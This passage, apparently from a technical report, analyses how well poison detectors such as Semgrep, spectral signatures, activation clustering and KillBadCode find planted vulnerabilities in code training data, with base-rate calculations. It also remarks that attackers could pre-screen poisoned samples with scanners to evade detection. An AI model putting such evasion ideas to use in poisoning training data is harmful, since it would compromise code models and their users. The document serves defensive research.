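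To illustrate the effect in the worked dataset, suppose that 10% of its 99,750 unpoisoned pairs involve security and that 40% of the solutions in those pairs are vulnerable, as in the middle estimate for model-written code. Suppose also that Semgrep performs on the security-related pairs as it did in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. The 1% is a cautious guess, since Semgrep's security rules flagged only about 1% of the functions from The Stack, counting both correct and incorrect flags.

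| Pairs | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security task, vulnerable solution | 3,990 | 54% | 2,155 |
| Security task, secure solution | 5,985 | 32% | 1,915 |
| Other task, secure solution | 89,775 | 1% | 898 |
| Total | 99,750 | | 4,968 |

Of the 4,968 pairs flagged, 2,155 are vulnerable, a precision of 43%. That is lower than the 52% in the test, but the base rate is now only 4%, so a flagged pair is about eleven times as likely to be vulnerable as an average pair. Applying the 32% false positive rate to every secure pair would have given a precision of 7%, which is far too low. Semgrep would still miss 1,835 vulnerable pairs.

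The result depends heavily on which flaws the dataset contains. If Semgrep did only as well on the security tasks as the analyzers did on DeepSeek's SecEvalPlus programs, it would find about 170 of the 3,990 vulnerable pairs, and its precision would be about 14%. A builder can check which precision figure is closer by reading a hundred randomly chosen flags from the dataset. Estimating recall takes more work, because the builder also has to look for vulnerable code among the pairs Semgrep did not flag.

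## How precise poison detectors are on code data

Detectors in this section are meant to find planted code, so flags on honest mistakes count as false positives. Most researchers have tested poison detectors on poison with a trigger, which is an easier problem. Improta is the main exception. The counts used earlier to define precision and recall came from one of five Semgrep runs in Improta's experiment. Improta also tested two detectors that search for traces of poison inside a trained model.

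The data consists of Python solutions paired with short descriptions, partly from two security benchmarks and partly from public code. Improta wrote a secure version of each newly added insecure solution and reworded the descriptions so that none hinted at a vulnerability. The training set had 1,200 pairs, and Improta raised the poisoning rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 samples, fine-tuning three small models at each rate: CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5.

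### Semgrep at five poisoning rates

The table shows Semgrep's results. Improta gives only precision and recall for the 15% run, so the counts in that row are calculated from them.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Secure samples flagged | False positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None present | 91 of 1,200 | 7.6% | Undefined | Undefined |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 of 1,140 | 7.0% | 30% | 58% |
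| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 of 1,080 | 5.7% | 54% | 61% |
| 15% | About 110 of 180 | About 52 of 1,020 | 5.1% | 68% | 61% |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 of 960 | 4.0% | 80% | 62% |

Semgrep's precision rises from 30% to 80%, mainly because the data contains more poison. Its recall stays near 60%, so it doesn't get much better at recognising poison. Even if the false positive rate had stayed at 7.0%, precision at 20% poison would have been 69%.

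The other 11 points come from the fall in false alarms. Semgrep checks each sample separately, so adding insecure samples can't stop it from flagging a secure one. The secure samples it no longer flags must have been removed from the dataset.

Improta describes adding 60 poisoned samples at each step, but each poisoned sample seems to have replaced a secure one. The run at the 20% rate had 129 errors and a reported accuracy of 89%, which fits a set of 1,200 samples. If the poisoned samples had been added, the set would have held 1,440 samples and the accuracy would have been 91%.

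The dataset description supports this. It lists 960 tasks with only a secure solution and 375 with both secure and insecure versions. Improta reserved 100 of the insecure solutions for testing, which leaves 275 tasks with both versions, enough for the 240 poisoned samples in the 20% run. The clean training set most likely combined the 960 secure-only solutions with the secure versions from 240 of those tasks, and the 20% run replaced all 240 with their insecure versions.

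On that reading, the 53 alarms that disappeared came from the 240 secure twins, a false positive rate of 22%. The remaining 38 came from the other 960 samples, a rate of 4%. Improta doesn't report this split, but it follows from the published counts. Each batch of 60 replacements removed between 10 and 18 alarms, so the pattern also holds at every step.

A likely reason is that a secure twin does the same job as the vulnerable code. It may still run a system command or load a file from a user, and a broad rule can match those risky functions even when the code uses them safely. Some twins may also contain a second flaw that the manual review missed.

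Semgrep flagged 62% of the planted insecure solutions, nearly 16 times its rate for the 960 unrelated samples but less than three times its rate for secure solutions to the same tasks. It is much better at telling security-related tasks from other tasks than at telling insecure solutions from secure ones.

In a real dataset, an attacker usually adds samples and can't remove other people's secure ones. A dataset with many security tasks should therefore have a false positive rate closer to 22%, while 4% or less is more plausible for general code such as The Stack. Neither rate accounts for data with many unintentional vulnerabilities, which were rare in Improta's data.

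### Spectral signatures

The second detector comes from image recognition. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trained a model on images that included up to a few hundred poisoned ones, each with a small mark and a false label. With as few as 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the images with one label, the model gave the false label to about 90% of marked test images. The defence works as follows:

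1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record each sample's representation, a list of numbers from one of the model's inner layers.
3. Subtract the average representation, to get each sample's deviation from the average.
4. Find the direction in which these deviations vary most.
5. Score each sample by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again.

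If *r* is a sample's representation, *m* the average and *v* the direction, represented as a vector of length one, the score is:

score = ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)²

The method works if the trigger strongly affects the representation. A trigger that always accompanies the false label is a very good predictor of that label, so training amplifies its signal. This pushes the poisoned samples away from the others in a common direction. On the image data, the method removed most of the poisoned samples, and often all of them.

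Tran, Li and Mądry also prove that the separation is reliable if the squared distance between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group and ε is the share of poison. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 49σ apart at 0.25%. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the condition gets harder to meet as poison gets rarer.

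The user also has to decide in advance how many samples to remove. The original rule is to remove 1.5 times the largest amount of poison the user thinks possible, so the method removes samples even from clean data. In Improta's test, the method flagged about 120 of the 1,200 clean samples with each of the three models, and about the same number in nearly every poisoned run.

The table compares its precision with that of a random pick.

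| Poisoning rate, and precision of a random pick | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 15% | 7% | 42% | 9% |
| 20% | 3% | 50% | 25% |

With AST-T5, the results are close to chance or below it. With CodeT5+, precision is two to three times the chance level at every poisoning rate. Recall with CodeT5+ was 28% at the lowest rate and 25% at the highest, so the higher precision at higher rates again comes from the higher base rate. Improta instead concludes that more poison helps the method separate the samples.

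With CodeBERT at 20% poison, the method found about 4 of the 240 planted samples, while random selection would have found about 24. CodeBERT's representations therefore contain a strong pattern that has little to do with poison, and the planted samples happen to fit it. Improta attributes CodeBERT's results to weak representations, since the model also wrote much worse code than the other two.

The choice of representation may matter more. Improta took it from the encoder, which processes the task description, while a separate decoder writes the code. A planted sample and its secure twin share a description, so they give the encoder the same input. Training on insecure code can alter the encoder, but the method doesn't directly examine the code the attacker changed. Its modest success with CodeT5+ could be because the targeted tasks are unusual as a group. Improta doesn't report whether the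 clean run flagged the same tasks, which would help test this explanation.

Improta also doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote the planted vulnerabilities. If they learned little from the poison, the method had little to find. However, *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) describes earlier work in which this kind of attack succeeded against CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and succeeded more often with more poison.

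### Activation clustering

The third detector, activation clustering, rests on the similar idea that poisoned and clean samples may lead to similar outputs through different activity inside the model. The user records the activity in the model's last hidden layer for each sample, reduces it to a few dimensions, and uses an algorithm to split the samples into two groups. The method then treats one group as poison.

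Improta tested two dimensionality reduction methods (PCA and t-SNE) with two clustering methods (k-means and agglomerative clustering). On clean data, one combination had an accuracy of 0.39 with CodeT5+, so it labelled 61% of the samples as poison, about 730 of the 1,200. Another combination had an accuracy of 0.99 with the same model, or about 12 false alarms. A user with no labelled poison could not tell which combination to trust.

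The problem is inherent in the method, because an algorithm set to produce two groups will divide any data into two. In clean code, the groups might separate long tasks from short ones, or web programs from calculations.

With poison present, precision rarely exceeded 30% to 50%, and recall was often below 60%. Improta summarises the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

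F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best F1 scores were 0.34 with CodeT5+ and 0.40 with AST-T5, both at 20% poison. At that rate, flagging every sample gives 100% recall and 20% precision, for an F1 of 0.33, so the best results are hardly better than flagging everything. The same is true of spectral signatures, whose best F1 was 0.34, while Semgrep reached 0.70.

### The same methods on poison with triggers

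Improta attributes the poor results to the lack of a trigger. That is probably part of the reason, but both methods have also done badly on code with triggers. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* tested them on four tasks with triggers in 1% of the training samples. On average, spectral signatures found 26% of the poisoned samples in one task and between 1% and 7% in the other three. Activation clustering found more in most cases, but flagged roughly 26% to 34% of clean samples.

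Better settings can help a poison detector. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that summarise Python functions. Without a defence, a trigger in the code always made the models produce a fixed false summary, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. They then filtered the data with spectral signatures in 28 settings and retrained the models.

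The usual settings stopped all three types of attack at 1% poison, but at 5%, two still succeeded at least 98% of the time. These settings were worse than the best available ones in six of the nine combinations of attack and poisoning rate. At 1% poison, scoring samples along ten or more directions worked far better than using one to three. At 5% and 10% it worked slightly worse, so a user who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell which setting to choose.

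These results measure whether the attack survives, so they can look good even when precision is low. Every setting removed either 10% or 15% of the data. When 1% of the data is poisoned and 10% is removed, at least nine of every ten discarded samples are clean, even if the method finds all the poison. Le and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of flagged samples that are clean, which is one minus precision, and this matters when comparing their results with other studies.

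High recall didn't always stop the attack either. When Le and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, against one type of trigger in data that was 1% poisoned, less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, so the method had removed more than 90% of the poison. The attack still succeeded every time. Triggerless poison may need more samples to work, so this result may not apply to it.

Both methods use a trained model to find suspicious samples in the data, whereas Yan and colleagues scan the trained model itself for signs of poisoning.

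### Detectors for inserted or altered code

Researchers have also built detectors specifically for poisoned code. They report much better results in some cases, but they tested these detectors on samples with inserted fragments or changed names.

KillBadCode, the detector from *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, uses a statistical model trained on about 2,000 clean samples to predict each token of code from the three before it. KillBadCode deletes each token of each suspect sample in turn and checks whether the rest becomes more predictable. It then adds up the gains in predictability for each token across the dataset, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and removes every sample that contains one.

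The adding-up step matters because ordinary code also contains surprising tokens. A strange name in one function adds little to the total, while a trigger such as `rb`, inserted into names in hundreds of samples, stands out.

Researchers tested the poison detector KillBadCode against five kinds of poisoning on each of four tasks: finding defects in C, finding duplicate code in Java, searching Python code and repairing Java code. None of the datasets contains instruction pairs. KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in all 20 tests. Its false positive rate was about 1.5% to 4% for code repair but reached 23% for defect detection. The 20 rates average just under 7%, although the paper's abstract gives 8.3%.

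The precision figures in the paper are too high for data with 1% poison. In one test, KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample and flagged 3.81% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 samples were poisoned, it would flag all 100 and about 377 clean samples, a precision of 21%. The paper reports 96%, which is close to what the same rates would give if half the samples were poisoned. At a false positive rate of 23%, precision on data with 1% poison would be 4%.

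KillBadCode depends on the same unusual tokens appearing in many poisoned samples. The insecure version of `get_user` contains only ordinary tokens, such as `execute` and `%`. If the detector selected `%` as a trigger, it would also remove every clean sample containing that symbol. The paper doesn't test triggerless poison, but there is little reason to expect the method to work against it.

*Train in Vain* (April 2026) is a harder test for detectors because its inert fragments come from varied Java code and so contain no fixed trigger. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, KillBadCode found 41% of them and flagged 24% of the clean ones. Those rates imply a precision of 16%, not much above the 10% expected from picking samples at random. CodeQL, run with rules for code quality rather than vulnerabilities, raised identical alerts on clean and poisoned code.

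DEPA, a detector for dead code, examines whole lines. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* on Python solutions paired with task descriptions, so their data is closer in form to instruction pairs. They added dead code, such as a loop that never runs, to 5% of the samples. DEPA uses a language model to score each line by how much more predictable the sample becomes without it. It flags a sample if any line scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above that sample's average line score.

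This rule probably produces many false alarms. If line scores followed a normal distribution, about 7% of lines would pass the threshold by chance. A clean function of eight lines, roughly the average in the smaller test sets, would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one such line.

DEPA's average F1 was 0.28. Tsai and colleagues don't report precision separately, but it would be about 16% if DEPA found all the poison. A higher threshold raised the F1 to 0.45, but the researchers chose that threshold by comparing results on the test data. The main competing detector, ONION, looks for odd words, while DEPA looks for odd lines. ONION scored 0.09 in most tests, about the same as a detector would get by flagging every sample when 5% are poisoned.

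DEPA was better at locating dead code within a sample, with an average accuracy of 0.85. Two static analyzers, Vulture and Pylint, identified none of the inserted fragments as dead code. However, triggerless poison replaces working lines with other working lines, so there may be no odd line to find. Queries built from strings are common in human-written code and may be as predictable to a language model as the secure version. Tsai and colleagues didn't test this.

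Ghannoum and Ghafari built CodeGarrison, a detector that learns from labelled examples. They collected 250,000 Java samples and poisoned half of them with four techniques that rename variables or add dead code. CodeGarrison uses three existing models to convert each sample into numbers, and a neural network learns to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. On test data, CodeGarrison had 94% precision and 93% recall. It wrongly flagged about 4% to 6% of clean samples, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

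Half of the test samples were poisoned, which raises precision, and the poison came from the same four techniques as the training examples. Ghannoum and Ghafari also retrained the detector four times, each time leaving out one technique and testing on it. Accuracy stayed above 92% for three techniques but fell to 61% for the fourth, where guessing would give 50%. For that technique, CodeGarrison flagged 77% of the poisoned samples and, by calculation, about 55% of the clean ones. Ghannoum and Ghafari explain that this technique barely changes the numbers that represent the code.

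CodeGarrison was not tested on triggerless poison. Someone could retrain it on planted vulnerabilities, but if the clean examples were all secure, the detector would learn to recognise vulnerable code and would flag accidental vulnerabilities too. If the clean examples included accidental vulnerabilities identical to the planted ones, the same code would be labelled both clean and poisoned.

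## What a flag means when poison is rare

Researchers mostly test poison detectors on data in which 1% to 50% of the samples are poisoned. In the example dataset, only 0.25% are. A detector with the same error rates on this dataset will be wrong about nearly every sample it flags, and better vulnerability detection can only partly fix this.

### From counts to a formula

In Improta's test with 5% poison, Semgrep flagged 58% of the poisoned samples and 7% of the unpoisoned samples. Suppose the same rates hold in the worked dataset.

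| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 146 | 104 | 250 |
| Innocent | 7,000 | 92,750 | 99,750 |
| Total | 7,146 | 92,854 | 100,000 |

Only 146 of the 7,146 flagged samples are poisoned, a precision of 2%, compared with 30% in the original test. Semgrep's detection rate and false positive rate haven't changed, but there are now 399 clean samples for each poisoned one instead of 19.

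With *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, true flags make up *rp* of the dataset and false flags *f*(1 − *p*). The precision formula given earlier then becomes:

precision = *rp* ÷ [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

With Semgrep's rates, this is 0.00146 ÷ (0.00146 + 0.0700), which again gives 2%.

Odds make the effect of a flag easier to see:

odds after a flag = odds before the scan × (*r* ÷ *f*)

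Before the scan, the odds that a given pair is poison are 1 to 399. A flag from Semgrep multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, 58% ÷ 7%, or 8.3, which raises them to 1 to 48.

This form separates how good the detector is from how common its target is. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, where the target was vulnerable code, Semgrep's likelihood ratio was only 1.7, but 39% of the samples were vulnerable, so its precision was 52%. In the worked dataset, the likelihood ratio is about five times as high, but precision is only 2%.

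A flagged pair is still about 8 times as likely to be poisoned as an average one, a ratio that *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) calls "precision lift". The flagged pairs are therefore worth reading first, but deleting them all would remove 48 clean pairs for each poisoned one.

The absence of a flag means even less, because almost every pair was already clean before the scan. About one in 890 unflagged pairs is poison, compared with one in 400 of all pairs.

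All of this assumes that the dataset contains poison. A builder who doesn't know whether it does might start from the earlier guess that one pair in 40,000 is poisoned. A Semgrep flag then raises the chance that a given pair is poisoned to about one in 4,800.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that watches computer networks for attacks.

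Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two attacks that leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, software that detects every attack record can wrongly flag at most about one harmless record in 100,000. If it detects only 70% of attack records at that false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls from 67% to 58%. If it detects them all but wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. False alarms therefore limit such a system far more than missed attacks do.

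Axelsson then looked at published tests. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some other systems came close to meeting the requirement.

More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found little improvement. In its example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, and a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, which is close to the best published results. The detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

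The problem is less severe for a dataset than for a network because a builder only has to scan the dataset once. At 12 an hour, one person could review the 7,146 flags in about 600 hours. But a person who reads a string-built query still won't know why somebody wrote it, while a network analyst can often find out what happened after an alarm.

Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of harmless events that a detector flags, the share of alarms that are wrong, and even the share of attacks that the detector misses. For Semgrep on the worked dataset, these would be 7%, 98% and 42%.

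Some later measures take the base rate into account. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes "intrusion detection capability", the fraction by which alerts reduce uncertainty about which events are attacks. By this measure, Semgrep would score about 20% in Improta's test and 13% on the worked dataset. The survey also describes measures that compare the cost of running a detector with the damage from missed attacks. A builder could make a similar comparison. If the odds that a flagged pair is poisoned are 1 to 48, deleting it makes sense only if leaving in a poisoned pair does more than 48 times as much harm as losing a clean one.

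### The false positive rate a detector would need

Suppose a builder wants at least half of the flags to be right. This is a modest goal, since studies of industrial control rooms that Axelsson cites suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Precision is 50% when true and false flags are equal in number:

*f* = *rp* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With Semgrep's recall, the limit on the false positive rate is 146 ÷ 99,750, or about 0.15%. Semgrep's measured false positive rate is 48 times as high. Perfect recall would raise the limit only to 0.25%.

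The table applies this to detectors from the previous section. The KillBadCode row uses its results on code repair. For that task, *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports average false positive rates of 2.2% to 2.5% in three runs with different clean reference samples.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures with CodeT5+ | 28% | 9% | 70 | 9,000 | 0.8% |
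| Semgrep | 58% | 7% | 146 | 7,000 | 2% |
| KillBadCode, on poison with triggers | 100% | 2.4% | 250 | 2,400 | 9% |
| Needed for 50% precision with Semgrep's recall | 58% | 0.15% | 146 | 146 | 50% |

When poisoned pairs are rare, about nine in ten of the pairs a detector flags can be innocent, even if it finds every poisoned pair and wrongly flags only one innocent pair in 42.

### The ceiling from innocent mistakes

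It might seem that a better vulnerability scanner would solve the problem. To see how far it could help, imagine a perfect one, and make three assumptions:

1. Every poisoned pair contains vulnerable code.
2. A share *b* of the innocent pairs also contains vulnerable code.
3. The scanner flags every pair with vulnerable code and no others.

This scanner has a recall of 100% for poison. It never flags secure code, but it does flag all the benign insecure code, so its false positive rate for poison is *b*. Its precision for poison is therefore:

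highest precision = *p* ÷ [*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)]

The table shows the result for the worked dataset.

| Vulnerable share of innocent pairs (*b*) | Innocent pairs flagged | Highest precision for poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 998 | 20% |
| 4% | 3,990 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 4,988 | 4.8% |
| 40% | 39,900 | 0.6% |

In the earlier estimates, *b* is near 1% for documented GitHub functions or a set of programming puzzles, and near 4% for a general synthetic set. The 5% value is close to what reviewers found in C++ answers. The 40% value is realistic only if nearly all the tasks resemble those in security benchmarks.

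The perfect scanner would reach 50% precision only if *b* were 0.25%, the same as the poisoning rate. The dataset would then contain only one accidental vulnerability for each planted one.

The ceiling also applies to scanners that miss many flaws, as long as they miss planted and accidental ones equally often. A scanner that finds only half of each produces half as many flags of both kinds, so the ratio between them stays the same. Any flags on secure code lower precision below the ceiling.

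For example, Semgrep flagged 4,968 innocent pairs in the earlier estimate for a general dataset, of which 2,155 were vulnerable and 2,813 were secure. It found 54% of the accidental flaws. If it also finds 54% of the planted ones, or 135, its precision for poison is 135 out of 5,103, or 2.6%. Eliminating every false alarm on secure code would raise precision to 135 out of 2,290, or 5.9%, which is the ceiling for *b* = 4%.

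Security teams have a similar problem with alerts that are correct but harmless. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. If only those two kinds of alert remained, the share associated with successful attacks would still be 0.02%. The alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

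The comparison is inexact because the centre's analysts could often recognise a benign trigger from what they knew about their own network, while a dataset builder usually knows much less about where a pair came from.

### Whether measured rates carry over

The precision figures for the worked dataset rely on recall and false positive rates from other data. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested how well this works in finance in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector treated sudden moves in the price of S&P 500 futures as signs of official announcements, such as new inflation figures. Official calendars showed which detections were right.

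The detector was run on three sets of dates. Its precision was 100% on the set where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% of dates did, and 18% where 10.5% did. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third set, whereas averaging the first two precision figures would have given 95.5%.

The result confirms that precision does not carry over from one set to another. Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false positive rate do, but their data only partly supports this. Recall was 90% on the first set and about 66% on the third, and they used each set's own recall in the formula. With 90% recall, the formula would have predicted 23% precision, which is still a much better estimate than 95.5%.

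The first set contained no false candidates, so its 100% precision says nothing about how often the detector raises false alarms.

Medical tests have the same difficulty. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which found that a test's error rates varied with how common the disease was. It also describes an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. If Semgrep's likelihood ratio were higher on the worked dataset than in Improta's test by the same factor, Semgrep's precision there would be about 9%.

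Code scanners vary at least as much. KillBadCode's false positive rate for one attack rose from 1.25% when 1% of the data was poison to 6.25% when half of it was. For Semgrep, the published counts implied a rate of 22% on secure versions of the targeted tasks and 4% on other secure code, while its security rules flagged only about 1% of functions from The Stack. With a recall of 58%, these rates give the following results for the worked dataset:

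| False positive rate | False flags | Precision for poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 998 | 13% |
| 4% | 3,990 | 3.5% |
| 7% | 6,983 | 2% |
| 22% | 21,945 | 0.7% |

The 2% figure could therefore be off by a factor of six, so a builder should measure the flag rate on their own data before relying on it. But most flags are false positives at every rate in the table.

Precision measured on a test set can be much further off. Semgrep's precision, for example, fell from 30% to 2%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall when attacks are rare, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contains an unrealistically large share of attacks.

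### Poison that the scanner does not recognise

The ceiling assumes that all poisoned code is vulnerable, but some isn't. *Train in Vain*, for example, uses inert fragments, and CodeQL raised the same alerts on clean and poisoned code. A flag that is equally common in both has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that a sample is poisoned.

If some of the poison is not vulnerable, the true precision is lower than the ceiling. In the worked dataset, if only half of the poison is vulnerable, a perfect scanner finds 125 poisoned pairs instead of 250. With *b* at 5%, its precision falls from 4.8% to 2.4%.

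It matters more if a scanner finds planted flaws at a different rate from accidental ones. Suppose it finds all the planted flaws but only half of the accidental ones, perhaps because the attacker used textbook examples that the scanner's rules describe well. With *b* at 5%, precision could reach 9%, almost double the ceiling. An attacker who can run Semgrep or Bandit before submitting would keep only the vulnerable solutions that neither tool flags, so the scan would find accidental flaws but no poison.

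### Detectors that look for something else

A detector that doesn't look for vulnerabilities can exceed the ceiling. KillBadCode, which looks for unusual tokens instead, has 9% precision in the worked dataset, above the 4.8% ceiling for *b* = 5%.

CodeDetector, from *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022), reportedly did far better. In test data with 2% poison, it found every sample that contained a single-token trigger such as `cf`, with 99.5% precision. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, it would raise roughly ten false flags in the worked dataset, for a precision of 96%.

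That would be an excellent result, but another team could not reproduce it. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports that the team had no access to CodeDetector's code, so they wrote their own version from the published description. Their version performed poorly, and CodeDetector's developers had not answered their questions.

Even if CodeDetector works as described, it depends on the trigger being rare in innocent code. The ceiling formula applies here too, with *b* as the share of innocent samples that contain the trigger. The token `get` appears in about 61% of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet. If an attacker used it as a trigger and a detector flagged every sample containing it, precision in the worked dataset would be at most 0.4%. But the KillBadCode paper found that a trigger as common as `get` makes the attack weaker, so an attacker who uses a trigger has to choose between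 an effective attack and a well-hidden one.

Triggerless poison largely avoids that choice, because the feature the attacker wants the model to learn is the vulnerability itself, which also occurs in unpoisoned code. The ceiling doesn't apply to spectral signatures and activation clustering, but their own errors kept their precision low on triggerless poison.

A builder can also raise the ceiling on precision by searching for a single weakness. SQL injection affected at most about 0.3% of the functions from The Stack. At that rate, a perfect detector for SQL injection would flag about 300 unpoisoned pairs in the worked dataset, and its precision would be 45% if all 250 poisoned pairs contained SQL injection. But the builder would need to know which weakness the attacker had planted, because a detector for a different one would flag none of the poisoned pairs.

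To do better without such knowledge, a detector needs evidence that is more common in planted vulnerabilities than in accidental ones, and the code in a single pair may not contain any.

### When all vulnerable code has to go

A builder who wants to remove all vulnerable code, regardless of who wrote it, doesn't have this problem. With *b* at 5%, the perfect scanner flags 5,238 pairs in the worked dataset, of which 250 are planted and 4,988 are accidental. Its precision is 4.8% for poison and 100% for vulnerable code.

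Mou and colleagues had this second goal when they built a small dataset for teaching models to write secure code. They used a model to classify newly generated programs and kept 1,200 that it labelled non-vulnerable. They could decide whether to keep a program without knowing why a flaw was there.

A builder with this goal also gets some protection from poison, because removing vulnerable code removes the planted vulnerabilities that the scanner finds. With Semgrep's recall of 58%, 104 of the 250 poisoned pairs would stay in the dataset, and it is unknown whether they would be enough for an attack to work. Poison that contains no vulnerable code would also stay.

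The builder would also learn little about whether an attack had happened. The perfect scanner would raise about 5,000 flags on a clean dataset of the same size, only 238 fewer than on the poisoned one.

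## How much clean data filtering discards and what that costs

The simplest response to a scan is to delete every flagged pair. In the earlier estimate for a general dataset, Semgrep flagged 4,968 of the worked dataset's innocent pairs, or about 5%. Deleting these pairs doesn't help a builder who is looking for poison. But 2,155 of them are vulnerable, so a builder who wants to remove vulnerable code discards only the 2,813 secure pairs unnecessarily.

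Other filters delete between about 1% and nearly all of the data. Researchers who retrained a model on the remaining data mostly found little or no drop in its average ability, but an average can hide a large loss on the tasks that scanners flag most.

### Discard rates from mild to strict

| Policy | Data | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Delete functions with a Semgrep issue of the highest severity | Functions from The Stack | At most 1.3% |
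| Delete every function Semgrep flags | Functions from The Stack | 5.0% |
| Also delete functions with syntax errors | Functions from The Stack | 5.8% |
| Delete every function Bandit flags | Functions from CodeSearchNet | 6.1% |
| Delete whatever Semgrep or spectral signatures flag | 1,200 clean samples | 10% to 18% |
| Keep only confirmed vulnerability fixes | GitHub commits | Over 99.999% |

Improta and colleagues started with 4,413,130 functions from The Stack. They deleted every function that Semgrep flagged and another 37,253 with syntax errors, 256,976 in total.

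They did not test a milder policy. Semgrep rated 18% of the issues as errors, its highest severity, and 80% as warnings, so deleting only the functions with an error would have removed at most about 55,800 functions.

However, a severity filter could miss many of the poisoned examples. A scanner can grade the same weakness, such as SQL injection, as an error in one function and a warning in another, because the grade depends partly on how easily someone could exploit the weakness in that context. Some planted queries would therefore count as warnings and stay in the data, though no one appears to have measured how many.

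Combining detectors discards more clean data. On the 1,200 clean samples in Improta's experiment, Semgrep flagged 91 and spectral signatures flagged about 120. Deleting everything either method flags would remove between about 120 and 211 samples, depending on how much the flags overlap. Adding activation clustering in its worst configuration would raise the loss above 60%.

The second detector also finds little extra poison. Suppose Semgrep and spectral signatures make independent errors in the worked dataset, at the rates Improta measured with CodeT5+ at 5% poison. Semgrep alone would catch 146 poisoned pairs and delete 7,000 clean ones, or 48 clean pairs for each poisoned one. Adding spectral signatures would catch about 29 of the 104 poisoned pairs that Semgrep misses and delete about 8,300 more clean pairs, or nearly 290 for each additional poisoned one.

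The strictest policy keeps only code that somebody has confirmed to be secure. He, Vero and colleagues came close to this when they built SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code. From more than 145 million commits, they kept only those in which CodeQL found a vulnerability before the change and none of that type afterwards. This left 1,211 verified fixes, which rebalancing and cleaning reduced to 465.

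That is one example per 312,000 commits, but it doesn't mean secure code is that rare. Most commits don't fix vulnerabilities, and a function that was secure from the start could not qualify. The loss at the analysis step is more informative. Five out of six candidate commits dropped out because CodeQL could not analyze them, usually because libraries the code needed were missing, which has nothing to do with the code's security.

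The remaining examples were also unevenly distributed across vulnerability types. Li and colleagues point out that SafeCoder's collection had 71 examples of cross-site scripting but only one of CWE-732 (incorrectly set permissions).

A looser form of verification accepts any solution the analyzers don't flag. Li and colleagues gathered 15,600 model-written programs this way, covering 78 combinations of weakness and language. For existing data, this means deleting every flagged sample, so code with vulnerabilities the analyzers miss counts as verified secure.

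### Average ability after filtering

To see how their deletions affected performance, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the full set and another on the filtered set. They tested both on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten Python problems with unit tests. The copy trained on the full set solved 51% and the other solved 50%.

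The difference was not significant (p = 0.688). An exact test gives this p-value if the copies disagreed on only six problems, four solved only by the full-data copy and two only by the filtered one. A rough 95% interval for that split runs from a gain of almost two percentage points to a loss of about four, which rules out a large drop in the average but not a small one.

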